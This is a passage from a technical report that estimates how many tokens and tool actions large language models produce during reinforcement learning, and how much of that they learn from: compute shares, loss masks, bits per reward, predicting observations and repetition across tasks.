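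Neither the announcement nor the phrase "pretraining scale" specifies a unit. If xAI meant FLOP, Grok 4's rollouts contained 60 to 75% as many tokens as its pretraining data, but if it meant GPU time, the figure is about 5 to 15%. xAI also announced a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of training. If that gain came from higher utilisation, R1-Zero's ratio would lead us to underestimate Grok 4's rollout tokens. The gain could also mean that the model learned more from each token.

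### Other estimates

Some of the lower figures are outsiders' estimates. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Alibaba's post-training for its Qwen models used around 5% as much compute as pretraining, and that Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% at launch. They believe Google used more post-training compute for Gemini 3, though still little compared with other large developers. They don't explain how they arrived at these numbers, so the estimates deserve less weight than a developer's own figures.

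*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 512 H800 chips for three weeks of reinforcement learning, or 258,048 GPU hours, for MiniMax-M1, another open model. The model has 46 billion active parameters, so each token takes about a quarter more arithmetic than in DeepSeek-V3. At R1-Zero's utilisation, the run would have produced 55 to 110 billion tokens. That is 0.7 to 1.5% of the 7.5 trillion tokens MiniMax had already used to continue pretraining an existing model, not counting that model's original pretraining.

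The table converts each share both ways. For GPU time, it uses a range of 0.05 to 0.15, which covers both R1-Zero's measured ratio and the factor of five.

| Model | Share of pretraining compute | Pretraining tokens | Tokens if the share is in FLOP | Tokens if the share is in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10%, all post-training (published) | 14.8 trillion | over 0.9–1.1 trillion | over 0.07–0.22 trillion |
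| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10%, all post-training (assumed) | 33 trillion | 2.0–2.5 trillion | 0.17–0.50 trillion |
| Qwen | about 5%, all post-training (Kourabi and Patel) | 36 trillion, as for Qwen3 | 1.1–1.4 trillion | 0.09–0.27 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | under 5%, all post-training (Kourabi and Patel) | 15–35 trillion (assumed) | under 1.3 trillion | under 0.26 trillion |
| o3 | 10% (assumed) | 15–35 trillion (assumed) | 0.9–2.6 trillion | 0.08–0.53 trillion |
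| GPT-5 | 10–200% (assumed) | 15–35 trillion (assumed) | 0.9–53 trillion | 0.08–10.5 trillion |
| Grok 4 | about 100% (inferred from xAI's statements) | 15–35 trillion (assumed) | 9–26 trillion | 0.75–5.3 trillion |

All of these models except DeepSeek-V4-Pro date from 2025, and current shares may well be higher. The assumed pretraining totals could also be too low for the largest closed models, and doubling a total doubles the result.

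A stated share may also include work that never reached the released model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, reports that post-training took about nine calendar days. That time included running each stage several times with different settings, and a lot of compute went to evaluation. Dividing the nine days by the length of pretraining would therefore overstate how much training the final model received after pretraining.

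At large companies, experiments take up most of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over roughly the following year. These percentages cover pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so they don't apply directly to the table. But if a company's reinforcement learning figure included experiments, the released model could easily have been trained on only a small part of the tokens that figure implies.

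### How Grok 4's tokens might divide

To judge how much a frontier model has acted, we also need to know how its tokens divide into reasoning, actions and observations. xAI hasn't published this division for Grok 4, but the measurements from open models make a rough calculation possible. It rests on these assumptions:

- Pretraining used 25 trillion tokens, and reinforcement learning took the same amount of GPU time.
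- Reinforcement learning used the chips a fifth as well as pretraining and included a reference model, so the ratio is 0.12 and the rollouts contain 3 trillion tokens.
- Agentic rollouts account for a quarter of these tokens, or 750 billion.
- Observations make up 60% of the agentic tokens.
- The model makes one tool call per 1,300 agentic tokens, and each call takes 100 tokens to write.

The one-quarter share for agentic rollouts is largely a guess. xAI trained the model to use a code interpreter and web search, but xAI also emphasises its collection of tasks with verifiable answers, many of which may not have required tools. For comparison, agentic tasks supplied 9% of the tokens Microsoft AI used to merge its specialist models.

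| Kind of token | Calculation | Tokens | Share of 25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 750 billion × 0.6 | 450 billion | 1.8% |
| Action | 750 billion / 1,300 × 100 | 58 billion | 0.2% |
| Reasoning and final answers | the rest of 3 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 10% |

The number of actions would be 750 billion / 1,300, or about 580 million. That is within the range Microsoft AI's agentic specialist might have taken in a few thousand steps. Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" would then mean one action token for every 430 tokens of pretraining text.

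Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Assumption | Range | Actions | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per unit of compute, relative to pretraining | 0.05–0.75 | 240 million–3.6 billion | 15 |
| Agentic share of tokens | 10–50% | 230 million–1.2 billion | 5 |
| Pretraining tokens | 15–35 trillion | 350–810 million | 2.3 |
| Agentic tokens per action | 1,700–900 | 440–830 million | 1.9 |

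The estimate depends most on what "compute" means, and second most on the agentic share. Better data on the length of tool calls would narrow it very little. The observation share doesn't affect the number of actions in this calculation, but it does affect how many tokens the environment returns. A share of 32 to 84%, the range suggested by the measurements above, would give the model 240 to 630 billion observation tokens. The number of action tokens also depends on the length of a call, and would be 29 to 115 billion at 50 to 200 tokens per call.

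Combining all the low assumptions gives about 44 million actions, and combining all the high ones gives about 15 billion. Even if Grok 4's pretraining used 100 trillion tokens, the high assumptions would give only 42 billion. xAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publicly stating its unit and the fraction of rollouts with tools, without revealing much about how it trains its models.

### Shares above 100 per cent

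A developer could use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and some probably will. Even then, the model is very unlikely to have taken trillions of actions. At one action per 900 to 1,700 tokens, a trillion actions take up 900 to 1,700 trillion tokens. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, this would require 80 to 190 times the FLOP of its pretraining, a share of at least 8,000%, even if every rollout were agentic. The share of GPU time would be higher still, because of reinforcement learning's low utilisation.

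A share above 100% may also result more from how little pretraining a company did itself than from how much reinforcement learning it did. Kourabi and Patel mention that companies such as Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, can use data from their own users to train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Such a company may start from a base model that someone else pretrained. Suppose it takes a model that was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, continues pretraining on another 500 billion, and then reports reinforcement learning at 200% of pretraining compute.

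If the company counts only its own pretraining, the rollouts contain

500 billion × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 trillion

500 billion × 2 × 0.75 = 0.75 trillion

tokens, which is 4 to 5% of what the base model had already read. With tools in every rollout and one call per 1,300 tokens, the model would take 460 to 580 million actions. If the 200% refers to the original pretraining instead, the rollouts contain 18 to 22.5 trillion tokens and 14 to 17 billion actions. The same percentage could therefore describe two amounts that differ by a factor of 30, and both are far below a trillion actions.

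Small models can also reach high shares with little compute. A model with 3 billion active parameters and 1 trillion pretraining tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain. Reinforcement learning with twice that compute would use about 1% of the FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The rollouts would contain 1.2 to 1.5 trillion tokens and at most about 1.2 billion actions.

Reusing a base model raises a similar problem. If OpenAI did build several generations of models on GPT-4o, it could compare all the reinforcement learning it did on that base with the single pretraining run. But that total would describe the latest model's own training only if each generation continued from the previous one's weights. If OpenAI went back to the base model, as DeepSeek did after R1-Zero, the total would include training the latest model never received.

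## Which of these tokens does the model learn from?

In pretraining, every token of a text is a target, meaning the update raises the probability the model gives it. In agentic reinforcement learning, normally only tokens the model wrote can be targets. Most tokens in many rollouts are observations, which the model reads but doesn't learn to predict.

### The loss mask

Developers exclude the observations with a *loss mask*, a list with a 1 or a 0 for each token of the rollout. In simplified form, training minimises

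loss = −(A / M) × Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

for each rollout. Here xₜ is the token at position *t*, and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading everything before it. A is the rollout's advantage, which depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. The mask mₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 otherwise, and M is the number of ones. As before, a positive advantage makes the model's own tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. The full method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the probabilities.

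In the rollout that repaired the averaging function, the mask is 0 for the 200 tokens of the task description and the 600 observation tokens, and 1 for the 400 generated tokens. If the advantage is 1.73, as in the earlier example, each generated token gets a weight of 1.73 / 400 = 0.0043. The edit that fixed the function gets the same weight per token as the closing summary. The observation tokens appear in the formula only to the right of the bar, as part of what the model has read before it chooses its next token.

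Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show why the mask follows from the goal of the training. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of each rollout's probability times its reward. In the notation used earlier, with segments *a* that the model writes and replies *o* from the environment, the probability of a rollout is a product of two kinds of factors:

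p(rollout) = Π p(aₜ | everything before aₜ) × Π P(oₜ | everything before oₜ).

Training needs the derivative of the logarithm of this product with respect to the model's weights. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term with an *o* then drops out, because the environment's behaviour doesn't depend on the weights. A Python interpreter prints the same error for the same faulty program whichever model wrote it. Only the terms for the model's own segments remain:

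∇ log p(rollout) = Σ ∇ log p(aₜ | everything before aₜ).

The model could also compute a probability for each observation token, but the environment didn't produce the token with that probability. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that including observations in this loss would give the model credit for tokens it did not produce. The effect would be worst in failed rollouts. Suppose a command correctly prints a file's contents, but the rollout later fails for another reason. Without a mask, the negative advantage would make the printed text less probable, so the model would learn to expect something other than what the file contains.

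Jiang and colleagues give the same reason in practical terms. Observation tokens are *off-policy*, meaning that the model being trained didn't produce them, and optimising on them can make training unstable. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) also mask the replies and mention instability in *AlphaApollo*, which describes a system for solving mathematical problems with tools. Both papers cite Search-R1, an earlier search agent, so they aren't independent confirmations.

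### How observations still affect the weights

Masked observations still influence training through the actions that follow them. Suppose that in some attempts at the averaging task, the model reads the division-by-zero error and then checks for an empty list, while in others it rewrites the arithmetic instead. If the first group passes the hidden tests and the second fails, the update makes the model more likely to check for an empty list after reading such an error. The update doesn't directly train the model to predict which command would produce the error.

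In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on unseen tasks from its training distribution from 34.2% to 54.9%, but it barely changed how well the model predicted terminal output in sessions recorded with a larger model. Prediction could still improve indirectly if the trained model were larger or the run much longer, since a model that anticipates the results of its commands should choose better ones.

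The indirect influence disappears when every rollout in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. Sixteen failed attempts may contain thousands of lines of error messages and file listings, but the model learns nothing from them. This is common for weak models. In the 8B experiments, the success rate was often below 15%.

### Bits per rollout

The argument that reinforcement learning provides little to learn from is usually about information. Toby Ord sets it out in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward can therefore supply at most one bit, however long the rollout was. For a task with success rate *s*, the average information per reward is

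H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

A pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.14 bits at 2%, because at low success rates most attempts fail and an expected failure conveys very little. Microsoft AI's filter keeps tasks with pass rates between 10% and 80%, so the rewards for those tasks carry an average of about half a bit or more.

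Pretraining supplies information with every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 65,000 takes 16 bits, or about 11 if the model already knows how common each token is. A partly trained model can also partly predict the next token from context, so Ord puts the new information at around 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. For reinforcement learning on long reasoning, he assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, so the reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that a rollout needs a million output tokens for tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do, which take a person about an hour and a half. The reward then supplies less than one bit per million tokens, about three million times less per token than pretraining.

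DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5,324,800 rollouts would give at most

5,324,800 × 1 bit = 5.3 million bits,

or 666 kilobytes, about the size of a novel stored as plain text. Any separate pass-or-fail check of the answer's format could at most double this. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would provide

14.8 trillion × 3 bits = 44 trillion bits,

more than eight million times as much. R1-Zero wrote 0.2 to 0.4% as many tokens as its base model had read, but its rewards contained no more information than 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text. At the average length estimated earlier for Microsoft AI's web pages, that is about 1,600 pages.

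The one-bit limit fits R1-Zero well because only its rewards came from outside the model. In agentic training, observations also come from outside, and they affect the update even though the mask excludes them as targets. Suppose a search returns the name of a city, the model copies it into its answer, and the grader accepts the answer. The update then makes that name more probable in that context. This probably strengthens the habit of copying from search results far more than the model's memory of the fact, but some information about the city may still enter the weights. The limit therefore applies to the reward, and the model could learn slightly more than one bit from an agentic rollout.

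### Are all bits worth the same?

Ord cautions that these ratios compare the most a model could learn from each kind of training, and that it may learn much less from either. He adds that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has very little value. A random seven-digit phone number on a web page, for example, contains 23 bits, as much as the rewards of at least 23 rollouts, but predicting it better would hardly improve a model at anything.

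A reward also concerns the model's own attempt. Web pages may describe a thousand common programming mistakes but omit the one this model keeps making, which a few hundred failed rollouts can reveal. A bit of information from these rewards seems likely to be far more useful than the average bit of web text, though nobody has shown that it's eight million times more useful.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching the model narrow skills in great depth, while the model gets its breadth from pretraining. That would fit the large gains in mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated this training, but the calculation of bits alone can't establish it.

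Developers can also design rewards that convey more than one bit. A grader that reported how many of 50 tests a program passed could supply up to log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry at most 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

*Distill Until Divergence* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) goes further and gives each generated token its own signal. After a rollout ends, a separate model with 27 billion parameters summarises what worked. If the rollout failed, the model also looks for the first decisive mistake that later actions didn't repair and writes a correction. The training program then compares each token's probability with and without this advice in the context, and adds the difference, multiplied by 0.001, to the token's advantage. In a failed rollout, it uses the summary for tokens before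 the mistake and the correction for tokens at the mistake. Later tokens keep only their ordinary advantage.

With this method, a model of 1.5 billion parameters succeeded at 80.8% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 62.0% for ordinary GRPO. Huang and Zhu took the GRPO figure from earlier reports, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. They also ran a more convincing comparison themselves, in which success fell to 72.8% when they placed the mistake at a random turn. This suggests that it matters a lot where in the rollout the extra signal goes. But a good part of the additional information presumably comes from the larger model that wrote the advice, rather than from the environment.

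### Training on the observations themselves

The replies already in the rollout contain much more information than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's average cross-entropy on terminal output was 0.29 nats (0.42 bits) per token for tasks like those in its training set. At that rate, the 600 observation tokens in the averaging example would contain about 250 bits, compared with at most one bit in the reward.

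ECHO, Shrivastava and colleagues' method, makes these tokens targets, but in a separate term that doesn't involve the advantage:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × average of −log p over the terminal output.

The second term makes the observed output more probable whether or not the rollout succeeded, so it avoids the problem with failed rollouts described above. It needs no additional rollouts or passes through the model, which has to compute these probabilities anyway. Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on 8,770 terminal tasks and compared each with one trained the same way but without the extra term.

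*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* presents PaW, a method that uses the same idea with a more selective loss. The paper tests PaW on WebShop and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with 3,827 task instances. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method and model | Test | Observations masked | Observations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
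| ECHO, Qwen3-8B | Unseen tasks from the training distribution | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| ECHO, Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| ECHO, Qwen3-14B | Unseen tasks from the training distribution | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| ECHO, Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| PaW, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| PaW, Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| PaW, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 80.6 |
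| PaW, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.5 | 70.5 |

Predicting the observations helped in every row. The doubled scores on TerminalBench-2.0, a public test of hard terminal tasks, are less reliable than the gains on the easier tasks because they rest on far fewer successes. The 8B model went from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks. A third model, which had first imitated about 15,000 sessions by a stronger model, only went from 34 to 35.

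Unlike GRPO alone, ECHO also greatly improved prediction of terminal output. For the 8B model, cross-entropy on this output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks from the training distribution and from 0.46 to 0.32 on a less familiar set. For a typical token, the probability the model assigned to what the terminal actually printed rose from 75% to 93% on the first set and from 63% to 73% on the second.

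The 15,000 imitated sessions let us compare learning from someone else's actions with learning from the replies to the model's own actions. On unseen tasks from the training distribution, Qwen3-8B reached 63.7% with ECHO and no demonstrations, and 63.5% with the demonstrations followed by ordinary GRPO. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO provided only about half of the improvement that the demonstrations did. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations also taught strategy, such as which commands to try first and when to stop.

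They also switched the reward off and trained their best 8B model for up to 100 more steps with only the prediction term, so the model acted, read the replies and learned to predict them. Success rose by 3.8 percentage points on tasks from the training distribution, and by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two less familiar sets when they removed rollouts with invalid commands. It fell by 3.9 points on another set. These are the best results reached during each run, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Still, they show that observations can improve a model's actions without any grader.

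### Which observations help?

PaW's control experiments test whether predicting any additional text might have helped. One control paired actions with observations that belonged to other actions. Its success rates were 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop, much closer to the masked baseline than to the full method. Another control used random tokens as targets and reached 69.8% and 60.8%, almost the same as the baseline. Most of the gain therefore depended on pairing each action with the observation it actually produced. A later section discusses whether the model gains causal knowledge from this.

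PaW helped most when the model rarely earned rewards. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters succeeded in only 4.0% of WebShop tasks after ordinary GRPO, because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. With PaW, it succeeded in 62.2%. Most other gains were far smaller. On question answering with a search tool, adding PaW to GRPO raised the average score by only about one point.

The loss function can determine whether predicting observations helps. When PaW used ordinary cross-entropy, as in pretraining, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, both below the masked baseline. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to the least predictable tokens. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − *p*, or 0.99 for a random identifier with a probability of 1%. PaW's replacement loss reduces this to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0099 for the same identifier,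 and ignores every token with a probability above 20%. PaW also uses only the 75% of actions about which the model was least certain.

This result seems to contradict ECHO, which uses ordinary cross-entropy and still improves performance. The weight on the prediction term may explain much of the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues found that weights of 0.01 to 0.05 worked well for ECHO. At 0.1 the results stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 the model in some runs ended up taking useless actions whose output was easy to predict. PaW divides the average reward by the maximum reward and sets the weight to 1 minus that fraction. If only success were rewarded, the weight would start near 1 and still be 0.4 at a success rate of 60%, which is eight times the highest weight that worked well for ECHO. Terminal output may also be a better prediction target than shop pages full of arbitrary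 product names.

The weight probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Model What Matters* (2026) tested ECHO-style prediction of full observations on question answering and web tasks, and found it unstable and sometimes worse than reinforcement learning alone. Its own method, which keeps only the parts of the environment's reply that matter for later decisions, improved results more consistently. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) criticises the reply as a target more generally, because it shows whatever the environment happened to reveal, which may not be what the model needs to know before acting. Its method, in which the agent helps choose what to learn about the environment, beat ordinary observation prediction by up to 6.3 and 6.2 points in two environments.

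Developers can also train on observations before the reward-based stage. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) proposes a separate stage of reinforcement learning where the model learns to predict the next state of the environment. Meta did this kind of training for *CWM* during mid-training and on a far larger scale, with more than 120 million traced Python functions and 3 million recorded agent sessions. In a trace, the action is a line of code and the observation shows the program's variables after that line runs. The agent sessions include failures as well as successes because the aim was for the model to learn how environments behave. Meta trained the model on both the actions and the observations in these sessions, but masked a random half of the observations because they were rather repetitive.

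CWM solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified after further training and with several candidate solutions per task. That score alone doesn't show how much the observations contributed, because the model trained with random masking wasn't compared with a fully masked one. The actions in the recorded sessions also came from other models.

### Observation tokens in the count

The usual mask excludes observation tokens from the prediction targets, so they shouldn't simply be added to the count of pretraining tokens. In the coding sessions measured earlier, observations made up 63 to 84% of the text, so at most 16 to 37% of the tokens would be targets in reinforcement learning. All the targets in a rollout share one reward.

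Masking the observations could make a large difference for Microsoft AI's agentic specialist. Each 1,000 steps at the longest limit returned an estimated 63 to 168 billion observation tokens. If all of them were masked, the model would predict none of them, and the rewards of at most 12 million rollouts would supply at most 12 million bits. If the model learned to predict the observations instead, and they were as predictable as terminal output was for Qwen3-14B (0.24 nats, or 0.35 bits, per token), they would contain 22 to 58 billion bits. A larger model would predict them better and so learn less from them, and many of the bits would be noise. Even so, training on the observations would increase the maximum information available to the model by a factor of well over a thousand, with no additional actions.

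## How many of the actions are distinct experiments?

A model that runs the same tests on the same broken code a hundred times has taken a hundred actions but performed one distinct experiment. Action totals include a lot of this repetition, because training runs a group of rollouts on each task and may return to the task later. Rollouts of the same task also tend to start with the same commands.

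### From rollouts to tasks

Dividing the number of rollouts by the group size gives the number of *task visits*, the times that training took up a task:

task visits = rollouts / group size.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used groups of 16 rollouts per task, so its 5,324,800 rollouts came from 332,800 task visits. Microsoft AI normally used groups of 128 for MAI-Thinking-1. A full MAI-Thinking-1 batch has 23 times as many rollouts as an R1-Zero batch, but fewer than three times as many tasks (94 compared with 32).

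The agentic specialist made an estimated 1.8 to 9.0 million agentic rollouts per 1,000 later steps, spread over about 14,000 to 70,000 task visits. Each visit produced 128 rollouts that started from the same files or database. At 20 to 50 calls per rollout, that is 2,560 to 6,400 actions per visit. The 35 to 450 million actions estimated earlier therefore had at most 70,000 starting points.

How often tasks are repeated depends on how many there are. Microsoft AI had 265,617 software problems and more than 130,000 synthetic tool-use tasks, or about 396,000 in total. One pass through all of them would take 5,600 steps at the higher rate of visits and almost 29,000 at the lower. Filtering would reduce the number of steps, because these rates count only the tasks that reached training and exclude those rejected as too easy or too hard. Even so, the agentic specialist may have seen most of its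 tasks only once or twice.

Smaller agentic runs have far fewer tasks. The terminal experiments with ECHO drew on 8,770 tasks and ran for 500 steps with 16 tasks each. That makes 8,000 task visits, which is less than one full pass. Amazon's coding stage had about 4,000 tasks.

Tasks can also resemble each other. Microsoft AI's software tasks come from 94,044 repositories, with almost three tasks per repository. Its synthetic tasks are much more concentrated, with roughly 870 for each of about 150 environments. Two tasks in the same travel-booking environment may involve different customers, but they share the same tools and the same rules for what the tools do.

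### DeepSeek-R1's questions

DeepSeek has disclosed enough about its questions to let us examine repetition more closely. The supplement by Guo and colleagues lists 80,000 questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The supplement's table seems to include 8,000 bug-fixing problems in the 17,000 coding questions, but the text lists them separately, which would make the total 88,000.

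R1-Zero's step count and its reported 1.6 passes over the data imply about 208,000 questions, far more than either total. DeepSeek also had 66,000 general prompts about helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness, but it used them for R1, not R1-Zero, and including them would bring the total to only 166,000. Unless the published list is incomplete, the figure of 1.6 passes may be wrong or refer to something else.

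If the published list is complete and the step count is right, R1-Zero went through its questions about four times and attempted each one 61 to 67 times in total. If there were instead 208,000 questions, it would have made about 26 attempts at each.

Many of these attempts must have repeated an earlier answer to the same question. The science questions are multiple choice, with four to eight options each, so 22,000 questions allow at most 176,000 distinct question-answer pairs. At 61 attempts per question, the model would have submitted 1.3 million answers. If every answer picked a valid option, at least 87% of them would be repeats. The model could still reach a repeated answer through new reasoning, but it would receive the same grade.

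The bug-fixing problems show that we can learn little about a model's actions from a list of its tasks. DeepSeek took these problems from real GitHub issues and supplied the faulty code and failing tests, much as Microsoft AI did for its agentic tasks. But Guo and colleagues state that R1 can't use tools, so it had to write each repair without running any code.

### Measuring tasks in human time

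Another way to measure variety is to ask how long people would need to do every training task once. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, made this estimate for Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments. They assumed that DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems that take a person five minutes each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes = 5.7 years

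of work around the clock, or about six years. They estimated that a developer who wanted to spend as much compute on reinforcement learning as on a frontier model's pretraining would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

The 600,000 figure appears to come from the wrong stage of training. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning. It sampled several answers per question from a partly trained model and kept the correct ones, so the same question can appear many times. DeepSeek published its list of reinforcement learning questions with the *Nature* article in September 2025, three months after Barnett and his co-authors made their estimate. With that list, the calculation becomes

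80,000 × 5 minutes = 400,000 minutes = 0.76 years

88,000 × 5 minutes = 440,000 minutes = 0.84 years.

If each task takes a person five minutes, R1's reasoning tasks therefore represent less than one year of human work rather than six, and 208,000 questions would represent only two years. Five minutes is a rough guess, since an Olympiad problem can take hours and a multiple-choice question perhaps one minute.

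The correction doesn't simply reduce the 10,000 years by the same factor. Barnett and colleagues scaled R1's six years up by a factor of 1,000, from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, an estimate that DeepSeek's published GPU hours later showed to be too high, to 6 × 10²⁶. This gave 6,000 years, and they judged 10,000 to be the right order of magnitude. Correcting only the number of questions would lower the 6,000 to about 800. But if R1-Zero used only 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP, as estimated earlier, the scaling factor rises to between 30,000 and 60,000:

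0.76 years × 30,000 = 23,000 years

0.84 years × 60,000 = 50,000 years.

The two errors partly cancel, so 10,000 years could be too low. It could also be too high, because the calculation assumes that developers keep R1's group size and number of passes. Barnett and colleagues consider this assumption uncertain. With groups of 128 instead of 16, each task would use eight times as much compute, and the requirement would fall to about 3,000 to 6,000 years. Longer rollouts would lower it further.

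Pretraining looks enormous by the same measure. Barnett and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens took tens of thousands of years to write. Even if they took only 10,000 years, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would represent about 490,000 years of writing at that rate, compared with less than a year for R1's questions. This ratio is far more lopsided than the token ratio of 0.2 to 0.4% because human time leaves out the roughly 60 attempts at each question and everything the model wrote in them. Human time is a reasonable measure of how varied the tasks are, but a poor measure of how much the model did.

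Agentic tasks probably add much more human time. If a programmer needed an hour for each of Microsoft AI's 265,617 software problems, the set would take 30 years of continuous work. The hour is an assumption, but this set alone would exceed R1's total if each problem took more than two minutes.

### Repeated commands

The number of tasks is the number of starting points, but a model can do many different things from each. In *TVCACHE*, Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat tool calls during reinforcement learning. They wanted to save time by storing the result of each call and reusing it when another rollout makes the same call.

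A stored result is safe to reuse only if the computer is in the same state as when the result was produced. If an agent displays a file, edits it and displays it again, the second display has to show the edited version. The system therefore keeps a tree of calls for each task. Each branch is a sequence of calls that some rollout has made, and a new call gets a stored result only if it and all the calls before it match an existing branch. The *hit rate* is the proportion of calls with such a match.

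In one rollout of the averaging task from the beginning of this report, the model runs the tests, edits the function and runs the tests again. In a second rollout, it also starts by running the tests, which is a hit, but then makes a different edit. The next test run uses the same command as in the first rollout, but counts as new because it tests a different repair. In a third rollout, the model lists the files before running the tests. This test run also counts as new by default, although listing the files changed nothing and the output will be the same as in the initial test runs of the other two rollouts.

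The table shows average hit rates over training. Attempts per task are the group size multiplied by the number of passes over the data.

| Tasks | Model | Distinct tasks | Attempts per task | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, easy | Qwen3-4B | 51 | 80 | 20.2% |
| Terminal, easy | Qwen3-14B | 51 | 40 | 25.3% |
| Terminal, medium | Qwen3-4B | 95 | 80 | 14.2% |
| Terminal, medium | Qwen3-14B | 95 | 40 | 16.7% |
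| Database queries | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 653 | 50 | 33.1% |
| Questions about videos | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 | 40 | 64.3% |

The video result is weak evidence of what models choose to do. The instructions require every rollout to begin by loading and preprocessing the video, so those two calls are nearly always repeats. When matching histories in this experiment, the system also ignored calls that don't change anything, which makes hits more likely. In the terminal tasks, which are a better guide to software agents, between one in seven and one in four calls were exact repeats.

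These rates are probably lower bounds on redundancy in those experiments. The strict matching misses repeats like the one in the third rollout above, and it also misses repeats that are worded differently. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues found few hits for video tools that take a question as text, because two questions with the same meaning but slightly different words count as different calls.

It's less clear what the rate would be in a large run. Hit rates rose with each pass over the data as the trees grew, so 128 attempts at the same task might produce more repeats than 40 or 80. But the terminal rollouts were limited to 2,048 tokens, and longer rollouts have more opportunities to diverge. Suppose each call has a 70% chance of following an existing branch, as long as all earlier calls did. The average hit rate is then

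(0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁵) / 5 = 39%

for rollouts with five calls, but only 6% for rollouts with 40. Once a rollout leaves the known branches, everything after that counts as new.

If the terminal rates of 14 to 25% applied to MAI-Thinking-1's agentic specialist, 26 to 390 million of its 35 to 450 million actions per 1,000 steps would be ones that no earlier rollout had taken after the same history. Exact repetition would then matter much less than the small number of starting points.

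### Comparing attempts from the same starting point

Returning to the same starting point also makes a controlled comparison possible. Someone who takes aspirin for a headache can't go back and see what would have happened without it, so researchers compare groups of similar people instead. A software environment can restore exactly the same situation as often as needed. Microsoft AI does this with fresh containers, and it also removes problems whose tests give different results when run repeatedly. So if one rollout passes the hidden tests and another fails, the cause is almost certainly something the model did differently.

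Text seldom shows what different actions would have done in the same situation. A commit shows the change a programmer made, and a later commit may show that it caused a problem, but they rarely show what twenty other changes to the same code would have done. A group of rollouts can show this because they all attempt the same task. The task's difficulty affects every rollout in the group, so GRPO largely removes its effect by comparing their rewards.

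Repetition also makes the comparison more reliable. Suppose half the rollouts in a group try one repair strategy and half try another, with true success rates of 50% and 70%. With 16 rollouts, the standard error of the observed difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 8) = 0.24,

or 24 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. With 128 rollouts it falls to 8.5 points, and the better strategy will usually come out ahead. Group sizes of this kind therefore buy some precision at the expense of variety.

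Still, two rollouts from the same starting point usually differ in dozens of ways. A rollout that tries the better repair may also have read more files or run the tests more often, and the final reward isn't enough to tell which of these mattered. A useless command in a successful rollout gets as much credit per token as the decisive edit. Over many tasks, useless commands should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates they cause should mostly cancel out, but this requires variety as well as repetition.

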